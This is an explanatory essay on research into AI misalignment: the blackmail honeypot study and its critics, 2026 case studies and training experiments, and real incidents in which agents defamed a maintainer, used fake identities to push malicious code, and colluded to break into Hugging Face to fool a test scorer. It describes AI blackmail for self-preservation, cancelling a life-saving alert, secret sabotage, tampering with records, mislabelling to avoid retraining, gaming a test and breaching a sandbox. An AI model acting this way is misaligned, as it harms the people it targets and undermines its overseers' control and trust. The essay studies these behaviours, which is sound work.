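| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Lynch was surprised that prompts written for one Claude model also worked, unchanged, on models from other companies. A quirk of Claude's training is therefore an unlikely explanation. The models' behavior could still have a shared cause, since they all learned from much of the same text, and Anthropic later suspected the stories about AI in that text.

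The team reported that either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals was enough on its own to produce blackmail. In a more extreme version, the model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Fortune (2025) reports that most models would cancel the alert when faced with both the threat and the conflict.

Some of the schemes were poor. Lynch mentions a run in which Claude emailed Kyle's wife about the affair, and another in which Gemini sent the incriminating messages to the whole company. Once a model had revealed the secret, it could no longer use it to blackmail Kyle. These runs are evidence that the models were willing to do harm, but they don't suggest much skill.

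A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The researchers therefore chose this plot partly for its effect, as a dramatist would, though that does not make the counts wrong.

### Whether the scenario was too much like a story

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who has written at length about how language models take on characters, called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work", according to thezvi. In his view, the scenario reads like a story built to end in blackmail. Nearly every email in Alex's inbox concerns either the shutdown or the means of stopping it, whereas most emails in a real inbox would be irrelevant. The affair is in the plot only as a means of stopping the shutdown. A model trained to continue text plausibly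 might produce blackmail simply because the text was leading up to it.

He later explained that he cared less about realism itself than about which real situation could put similar text in front of a model, and whether the model's response would then do harm. The scenario was so strange that he could not work out its real equivalent.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its models, agreed that the scenario relied on an unnatural combination of events and that the team had deliberately removed the compromises a model might otherwise choose. He also thought it likely that the models were often continuing what looked to them like fiction. But he defended the study as an existence proof, because some models acted harmfully even though nobody had told them to and Anthropic had trained its own not to. He argued that if a fictional-looking situation is enough to make a model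 blackmail someone, its safety training has failed.

An existence proof needs only one genuine case, so Hubinger's defence holds even if the scenario is absurd. But the team kept revising the prompt until models blackmailed people and then counted how often they did so, which is a form of conditioning on the outcome. The 96% figure is therefore the rate for one very effective prompt, not a base rate.

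A few commenters objected that blackmail might be defensible in Alex's position, or at least that many decent people would resort to it. Hubinger replied that models blackmailed Kyle even when they had no goal to protect except staying in operation, and that self-preservation is a reasonable motive for a person but a frightening one for an AI.

In his own rewrite of the scenario, nostalgebraist made the shutdown an ordinary business decision to switch one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model. He removed the rushed timetable, made the staff more professional, and changed the surname of Kyle's lover because Claude kept guessing that she was related to the chief executive. He wrote three versions, one without the affair, and ran each ten times on Claude Opus 4.

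He expected the bad behaviour to go away, but the model accepted the change without resistance in only about half of the runs. In others it told colleagues about the affair or made up technical reasons why the switch would be unsafe. In its written reasoning, the model often treated the switch as its own death. He found this more alarming than the original study because he could imagine a real company sending a model similar messages.

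Blackmail almost disappeared. He counted one case in 30 runs, though he thought he might have missed one or two subtle attempts, and ten of the runs had no affair to exploit. He suspected that he had accidentally made it less clear that only the technology officer could be reached. If so, blackmail depended heavily on the victim's isolation, which a scenario writer can guarantee but which is usually absent in a real company. Behaviour that looked like a wish to resist replacement depended less on the plot.

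The self-preservation did depend on one sentence in the instructions, which told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist deleted that sentence from one of his versions, none of the ten runs showed any sign of self-preservation. In Anthropic's original scenario, the models still resorted to blackmail without it. Ten runs are too few to settle much, but the results suggest that an explicit hint can lead a model to protect itself even in a much less dramatic plot, and that a dramatic enough plot can have the same effect without the hint.

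### The comparison with ape language

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticised the study of AI scheming more broadly. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and a gorilla called Koko learned over 1,000 signs. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

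Summerfield and colleagues think that the writers of honeypot scenarios can prompt models in a similar way. They cite the blackmail test, noting that Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that it blocked other solutions and put the model under strong pressure. They also discuss the report that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing. The researcher supplied steps that the model could not manage alone, as a novelist does for a villain.

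Their main remedy is a control condition. A model that has to choose between finishing a task and obeying a shutdown order has conflicting instructions, and it may waver between them for reasons unrelated to survival. Researchers could check by giving it a harmless task with an equally strong conflict, such as recommending one dessert after learning that another is better. If it wavered just as much, the shutdown result would be far less worrying.

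They also compare models to actors. Playing a gangster convincingly on stage doesn't make someone likely to shoot people at home. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a fixed character from one scenario, but it is less reassuring when a model has real tools. Unlike an actor with a prop gun, a model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a working email account sends a real threat.

Summerfield and colleagues separate propensity, the tendency to attempt an act, from capability, the ability to carry it out. Much of their criticism is that these tests may not measure even propensity, because nobody knows whether a model would act the same way in a less contrived situation.

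### The Summer 2026 case studies

A year after the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested newer models in new scenarios (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). They devised simulated workplaces in which an AI agent could plausibly do harm. Petri, an automated auditing tool, ran the scenarios, using one language model to simulate the workplace for the model being tested. The researchers read the transcripts, revised the scenarios and looked for striking failures.

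They then ran each of three scenarios 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. In another, a founder closing his company asks for help hiding a payment to himself. In the third, an agent believes its company is about to publish a misleading safety result.

| Scenario | Behaviour counted | Highest rate | Models with none |
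|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed experiment | Secretly altering the work | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | 10 of 12 |
| Founder's payment | Changing records to hide evidence | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | 2 of 13 |
| Misleading safety result | Sending confidential information outside | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | 6 of 13 |

In the fraud scenario, Grok 4.3 tampered with records in 19 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In the disputed experiment, many models interfered without permission but told the team what they had done. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly hid its interference.

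Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models. A model with no hits in twenty runs could have a true rate of up to about 16%, and one with three hits could have a rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The team also developed the disputed experiment largely on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model with a low score may not have been tested on a version of the story that would have produced a hit.

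The fraud scenario is about helping a human schemer. An obedient AI agent could replace some human accomplices, which would reduce the risk of a leak. But the agents were unreliable, unlike most film villains' henchmen. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading notice and altered a record, then refused to make up a board approval. In another, it discovered the fraud and warned the company's lawyer and the investors from the founder's laptop.

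The team also ran an experiment with the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. They showed models transcripts of an AI refusing an instruction on ethical grounds and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. In some prompts, they told the models that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When told instead that transcripts labelled *compliant* would be used this way, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%.

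The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must have changed the answers. This comparison is much better evidence of behaviour directed at an outcome than a single dramatic transcript. The effect was much smaller in models from other companies, which mislabelled between 1.1% and 14.4% of cases under the first prompt. But the researchers chose transcripts about issues that matter particularly to Claude models, such as AI welfare and mass surveillance, and might have found similar behaviour in the other models with different examples.

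The labelling task also involves almost no plot, because the model can influence the supposed training by writing a single word and has no victim to persuade. Whether that word would change a later model depends on the training process, which the prompt only describes.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a scenario because it recognises that it is probably in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. In the 2025 study, Lynch's team asked Claude Opus 4 to judge whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test.

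This result complicates the view that the model was just continuing a story. If it blackmailed Kyle because blackmail fit the plot, noticing that the plot was artificial should not have made it stop. One possible answer is that the model treats a test and a thriller as different genres. It may act like a well-trained assistant when it recognises a test and like a cornered AI when it doesn't. The result is also only a correlation, because the team didn't control whether the model concluded that it was being tested.

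Evaluation awareness makes the later scores hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never resort to blackmail in the test. Sonnet 4.5, released shortly before, had a blackmail rate close to zero after training on similar honeypot scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

By then Anthropic itself had doubts about the test. It withheld the full results from its safety report on Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, because the model so often said it was in a test. The company expected that the model also recognised the scenarios when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. Newspapers around the world had already covered the blackmail story, so later models may well have been trained on that coverage. They could then recognise the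 scenario, as airline staff who had seen *The Doomsday Flight* could recognise a threat copied from it.

Researchers have interfered with the model's internal workings to try to measure how much recognizing a test affects its behavior. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that they found internal patterns associated with artificial situations, which became active when the model read the blackmail emails. Suppressing these patterns made the model mention testing less often and, in some cases, behave worse. Lynch and colleagues reported a later experiment of this kind in which Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

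A rate of 7% is far below Opus 4's 96%, so recognising the test probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. But suppression may be incomplete, and a model that never blackmails Kyle could do something equally bad in a scenario that nobody has written. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

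In the Summer 2026 results, models that suspected a test did not always behave well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model that regularly sabotaged the experiment in secret, also voiced suspicion most often, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. It may have treated the scenario as a story in which an AI rebels. Lynch and colleagues chose main examples in which the model never mentioned a test, but they acknowledge that it might have recognised one without saying so.

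### How realistic the scenarios look

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents a benchmark of 904 scenarios that test models for dishonesty, manipulation, scheming and other faults. To assess realism, Petrova and Burden recruited 100 participants with specialised knowledge of AI, who rated 100 of the scenarios from 1 to 5. Five people rated each scenario, and the average for "overall realism" was 4.10.

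That average includes how clear the user's intent was (4.35), how important it was for an AI to handle the situation well (4.23), and whether the scenario tested the intended behaviour (4.17). A scenario can score well on all three and still be far-fetched. The two ratings closest to the ordinary meaning of realism were lower, at 3.91 for natural-sounding exchanges and 3.86 for plausibility. Petrova and Burden attribute the plausibility score partly to deliberate attacks on the model, which they included to test its limits.

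Even a high plausibility rating would show only that a scenario seems likely to a reader, as Iago's luck does to an audience. To find out whether scenarios resemble real use, researchers would have to compare them with records from deployed models and check how often an agent comes across both a threat to itself and a secret it could exploit.

### Simulated people as cooperative victims

In longer tests, a second language model usually writes the other characters' replies. If it makes those characters too trusting or agreeable, they will go along with a weak scheme and make it look effective. The tested model may also be more willing to lie again after its first lie succeeds, so agreeable characters could raise its measured willingness to scheme as well as its apparent success.

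The safety-result scenario gives some evidence of this. After failing to get its warning outside the company, the agent gives documents to a nervous junior employee called Jenny and helps her word a public question. She posts it, and researchers at other companies respond in the way the agent was aiming for. The auditing model played Jenny and her colleagues from detailed instructions, which barred every character from suggesting a leak. Lynch and colleagues report that a more active human intermediary in earlier versions led Claude Opus 4.5 to disclose information more often.

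Simulated people can also be less gullible than fictional victims. In the disputed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly prevented the planned change to a model and then reported that everything had gone normally. The project leader asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the report left anything out, the sort of questions Othello never asks Cassio. Gemini immediately admitted what it had done.

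The scenario's writers had left a gap in the company's checks that made the sabotage possible. A real company might have closed that gap, or it might have had a worse one and a manager too busy to question the agent. To measure how likely such a scheme is to succeed, researchers would need real employees in these roles, free to check the agent's work, consult each other or switch the agent off.

The blackmail test ends before Kyle can reply, so nobody had to write a convincing response for him. He might give in, but he might also confess to his wife, report the threat to the board, or bring the shutdown forward now that he knows what the system does with his email. Claude Opus 4 sent threats in 96% of runs, in a situation written to leave it little else to try, but the test did not measure how many of those threats would have kept it running.

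## Training experiments on what models take from stories

The blackmail test shows that some models will threaten people, but it doesn't show where they learned to do so. To find out, researchers change the text a model learns from, keep the rest of its training the same, and measure how its behaviour changes. A few teams have done this with stories, mostly about AI systems.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

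During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text, including novels. Its developers then train it on examples of a helpful and harmless assistant, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks.

In May 2026, Anthropic considered three explanations for why Claude 4 had blackmailed Kyle. The company's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Training meant to improve other abilities might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining.

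Anthropic now thinks the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of its safety examples at the time were ordinary chats, in which the AI had no tools such as an email account. The company says the model treats the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI to do in one. This explanation is close to nostalgebraist's original complaint about the test.

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 in another honeypot scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, and varied the name the prompt gave the AI. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, so its good behaviour seems to depend partly on playing the character "Claude". But it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, and the experiment doesn't show where the other character comes from, which could be science fiction about computers or office thrillers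 about people.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

For a more direct test, Anthropic generated stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. The stories were obviously fictional, had nothing to do with blackmail, and totaled 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly a hundred novels. The researchers took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on the stories and then on a generic set of chats, and compared it with a model trained only on the chats. The model trained on stories misbehaved significantly less in the honeypot scenarios.

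A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Both models used in these experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so they couldn't have recognised the scenario from news coverage, as later models might.

That fall can't be attributed to the stories alone, because the other documents described the desired behaviour directly. In a separate comparison, Anthropic added about 12,000 stories to its existing documents, and blackmail and other misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The narrator of these stories describes what the AI thinks and feels as it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Anthropic suspects these descriptions help, but says any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well.

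The company also trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do harm in similar scenarios. This only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypot scenarios from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new refusals with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its values, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI still refused in every example but usually gave reasons, and training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

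An even less similar set of examples, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked better. Three million tokens of this advice improved the model's behavior as much as 85 million tokens of refusals with reasons. The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs instead of about 1%.

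These results fit the robotics researchers' expectation that a teacher's goals would transfer to a new situation better than his actions. They also suggest that a villain who explains himself, as Iago does in his soliloquies, could influence a model more than one who hides his motives. Anthropic tested only good characters, so the point about villains is a guess.

### Adding and removing text about AI

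Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining itself. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. They then asked the models thousands of questions that described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers want.

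For some of the questions, the team had generated training documents about AIs in similar situations. The rest had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
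| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text and included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots. The filter removed factual writing about AI along with stories about evil computers such as HAL 9000. The table therefore shows the effect of writing about AI in general, not of stories specifically.

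The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples do harm. Random guessing would give 50%, and the rate didn't rise on questions without matching documents. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of training, the rate on the matched questions rose to 67% in one model and 73.5% in another.

The fall to 9% is much larger, but the models had in effect been trained for this test, with about 2,800 documents for each matched question. The 6% on the other questions shows that what the models learned also applied to new situations, at least when they only had to choose between two written answers.

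Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, so removal may not be the best remedy. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on misaligned examples throughout pretraining even made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

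Tice and colleagues also tried training on fiction alone. One collection put friendly AIs into old novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. Both worked much less well than the documents written around the test situations. The researchers point out that much of a novel describes scenery and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

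This result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's success in training models on stories. Anthropic used larger models. It also asked for stories in which the AI embodies the constitution, and these may have shown an AI making decisions more directly than a story about a companion on a raft does. Neither team trained its own models on the other's stories, which would have been the simplest way to find out why the results differed.

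### Other explanations for the effect

Anthropic said on Twitter that it believed the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". The LessWrong post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that this claim went well beyond the evidence. The post uses "hyperstition" to mean the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. It accepts that pretraining affects behaviour, but argues that the experiments had not shown that stories about *AI* were the cause.

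The post and the discussion below it offer other explanations. The model may have learned from stories about human blackmailers and played the part of the disgruntled employee. It may have followed cues planted in the scenario, as nostalgebraist argued. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In each case, a large number of new stories could have overwhelmed the effect of the real cause even if they were unrelated to it.

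One commenter correctly replied that pretraining could be the cause of the blackmail even if later training is the better way to fix it. The story experiments show that expectations from pretraining can survive the usual assistant training, but they don't show which part of the pretraining text those expectations came from.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) makes the explanation based on human stories more plausible. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none of which included an AI, in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking insults the helper, who stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. The researchers then tested the model as an ordinary assistant on new topics. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a simulated user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful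 advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

Models also learned preferences that no character stated. In another set of stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but her body language suggests that she dislikes them. Models trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks when offered an alternative.

*Story Imprinting* also found that models learn more from characters who resemble the assistant. When helpful characters had a habit of mentioning bees and dismissive ones had a habit of mentioning crows, the assistant mostly picked up the habit of mentioning bees. A loyal employee who turns to blackmail when his company discards him might therefore influence a model more than a career gangster would. But these experiments trained a finished model on thousands of similar stories, and such stories may have much less effect when scattered through pretraining.

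The theory about reinforcement learning looks weaker. In one of Anthropic's document experiments, the comparison model blackmailed Kyle in over 60% of runs before any reinforcement learning. The only complication is that its chat examples came from another model's reinforcement learning, so some of the effect could have come from them. Anthropic's own argument is less convincing. It points out that misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, but the exercises were meant to teach harmlessness, so they can't show what rewarding a model for solving coding problems would do.

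Models can also learn to misbehave without stories. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on artificial records of an AI using tools. In a test from the blackmail study, the trained model leaked confidential information in about 24% of runs, up from 4.6%. Filtering the training records made little difference. Blackmail stayed below 3%, so the experiment doesn't explain why Claude blackmailed Kyle so often.

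### How to separate the explanations

The cleanest experiment would remove text from the training data rather than add it. Researchers would train four matched models from scratch: one without writing about rogue AIs, one without stories about human blackmailers, one without either, and one with both. Neutral text would replace whatever was removed. Researchers would then give every model the same further training and run the blackmail test before and after reinforcement learning. They would also run a version of the test in which the affair and the shutdown are buried among hundreds of routine emails.

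| If the main cause is | Blackmail should be much rarer |
|---|---|
| Writing about rogue AIs | In the models trained without it |
| Stories about human blackmailers | In the models trained without them |
| Cues planted in the scenario | When routine emails bury the cues |
| Reinforcement learning | Before reinforcement learning |

The causes could also combine. If either kind of story is enough to teach blackmail, only the third model will improve. If a model needs both a familiar story and obvious cues, removing either will help.

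Tice and colleagues came closest to this when they filtered out discussion of AI, but they removed both fact and fiction and left in text about human blackmailers. Their models were also too small for a test that involves long documents and tools. Training each one took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, and larger models would need far more. Finding every scene of human coercion in a library of novels would also be harder than finding every mention of HAL 9000.

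Anthropic could answer part of the question with a cheaper experiment, by repeating its story training with kind, ethical people in place of the AIs. If blackmail fell just as much, that would mean the way stories portray AI matters less than the company believes.

### Willingness and skill

All of these experiments measure what a model tends to try. Tice and colleagues say their measurements "reflect propensities rather than execution". In *Story Imprinting*, another model judged whether the advice was harmful, but no real person had to decide whether to follow it.

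The training experiments support the prediction that an imitator can pick up a fictional schemer's goals. The same theory predicted that the imitator would gain little skill, but no published study appears to have tested this. Such a study would compare how well a model's plans work when learned from fiction and when learned elsewhere.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models on the words of malicious characters barely changed their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, whereas models trained on incorrect advice did worse. A model can therefore take on a villain's character without losing much general knowledge. This suggests that a model imitating a film villain won't necessarily be as careless as one, although an academic exam doesn't test whether the model's lies would be believed.

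*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly reports that training a model to play a character could change its behaviour with surprisingly little change in what it internally treated as true. If this also applies to beliefs about people, a model could adopt Iago's aims while keeping a realistic idea of how often husbands believe slander. But the study also found that emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, did change what the model treated as true, well beyond the subject of the training.

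Fiction may also teach models something useful about people. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, compared versions of BERT, an early language model, trained with and without novels. They concluded that fiction mainly contributed the ability to invent plausible people. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that novels are valuable because their characters know only part of what the others are thinking, misread each other and then correct themselves. The paper describes its claim that this improves models as a hunch. If it is right, a model might learn more about how people get found out from Jane Austen's novels than from thrillers.

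To test skill at deception directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on fictional schemes and another on true accounts of similar schemes, including failed ones. A third copy would get neither. Each copy would then play a game in which it tried to deceive volunteers, who could check its claims, talk to each other or refuse to play along. Before each attempt, the model would predict its chance of success. If a model had learned from thrillers how schemes play out, its predictions would be much higher than its actual success rate.

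The researchers would have to make every model attempt the same deceptions. If the models could choose, a cautious one might try only the easy cases and look more skilled than it was. The researchers would also need about 290 attempts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%.

### Whether models notice contrivance

A model that recognises when a plot is contrived could discount it, and so avoid learning that lies usually work. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether models notice plot holes. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) made plot holes by taking a fact from the first act of a story, having a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and attaching the rewritten later acts to the original beginning. People checked that the results contradicted themselves. The researchers then asked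 models to tell the altered stories from the originals. Half the stories were altered, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | Correct on short stories (average 731 words) | Correct on longer stories (average 2,703 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 64% | 56% |

Nine undergraduates studying English matched Claude's 76% on the short stories, but they judged only 50 of them, so the tie is approximate. On the longer stories, which were still much shorter than a novel, almost every model did little better than guessing. Extra time to reason usually helped very little.

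When a character bluffed or pretended to be nice, the models sometimes mistook the deception for a plot hole, as though the author had forgotten what the character was like. The students rarely made this mistake. Most of their errors came from overlooking details.

Models also added contradictions to stories they wrote. Ahuja and colleagues had models retell fairy tales in a modern setting. Their best error detector flagged 14% of the originals and 27% to 53% of the retellings. For example, a horse might talk to its owner in a modern city without anyone reacting. In a summary of another tale, Claude 3.5 Haiku left out a dragon's brothers waking him, so the dragon chases the prince while apparently still asleep. A reader can guess the missing step in a story, but leaving a step out of a real plan could make it fail.

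The models in the table date from 2024. Newer ones probably do better, but nobody seems to have published comparable detection scores for them. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that more recent models still made consistency errors when writing long stories, especially about facts and the order of events. Avoiding errors while writing is a different skill from noticing them, so this shows only that models still have some trouble with consistency in stories.

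Even a perfect score on detecting plot holes would not show that a model recognises contrivance. The dropped handkerchief and Emilia's silence in *Othello* are unlikely, but they contradict nothing in the play. Ryan distinguished plot holes from the cheap tricks that authors use to move a plot along. Ahuja and colleagues cite her and leave coincidences and convenient events to future work.

Researchers could test whether a model recognizes contrivance by stopping an unfamiliar story just before each lucky break and asking the model how likely that event is to happen next in a thriller, and how likely it would be in real life. A model that has learned that events unfold differently in fiction and in reality should give very different answers, and researchers could compare its real-life estimates with how people behave. The model might still not use those estimates when making its own plans,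 just as readers repeat errors from stories even after being warned about them.

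## What happened when AI agents schemed against real targets

In the blackmail test, Kyle, the executive, never gets to respond to the threat. In 2026, AI agents acted against real people and companies, and no author had scripted their responses. Two of the agents needed a person to give in, while others broke into computer systems without having to persuade anyone.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

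Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free graph-drawing library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the software. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved.

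The agent responded by publishing an article about Shambaugh. He says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent went through his past work, searched the internet for personal information and presented invented details as fact. It accused him of prejudice and said he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

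The scheme was crude. The agent published without first making a threat, much like the model that told Kyle's wife about the affair. It listed the speed improvements Shambaugh had made himself as evidence that he was a hypocrite. One reader of his blog thought the list was such high praise that Shambaugh should frame it.

Shambaugh didn't give way. He replied with an explanation of how contributors should behave, written mostly for other agents that might read the page. MJ Rathbun apologised and went on proposing changes to other projects. Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual but thought it would work today on the right person, such as someone with a real secret. He also wondered what would happen if a future employer asked a chatbot to review his job application and the chatbot found the article.

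The attack failed but still did some harm. The article stayed online after the apology, and the press coverage made things worse. The technology publication Ars Technica withdrew one of its articles after Shambaugh complained that it contained quotes fabricated with AI, 404 Media reported.

The agent may not have acted alone. Its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the account reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator said they had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and usually answered its messages in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but kept the agent running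 for six days afterwards.

The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to let humans intimidate it and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written some of the combative lines itself.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He set out the evidence for each possibility, but these are one person's estimates. Lynch and colleagues, who ran the blackmail test, treat the case as a real-world warning sign. If the operator did order the attack, it shows how easily a person can harass someone with AI but is little evidence of what agents do when left alone.

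### The agent with invented identities

The second case happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents with a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour.

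AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35. AISI found none in the remaining 44 runs, which were split among five other models.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

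Like Iago, this agent studied its target and hid its purpose behind people who seemed to have no stake. But the maintainer could read the code, and rejected it. A member of the public also became suspicious and opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. Unlike Othello, both looked at the evidence before acting on it.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some of the actions had limited effects outside the test. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI also warned that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, Mitchell (2026) reports that security specialists raised a similar concern about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

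Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but AISI had not explicitly forbidden it either, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI thinks the agent deceived people because it was persistent and the challenge was hard. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits, but it also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

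AISI doesn't know how far the agent believed that the maintainer and the others, who were real people, were characters in a fictional test.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI finding out what had happened.

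METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 of these agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its internal systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

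METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their methods. They hoped Hugging Face's data would show them how to fool it.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. They expected the check only because of how they read a research paper about the test, and they broke into a company to get around it. By 13 July, they still had no general way to fool the scorer.

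The agents had to persuade each other to join this attack, though no human had to cooperate. Some agents acted as recruiters. When others were running out of time, the recruiters pressed them to take part in experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

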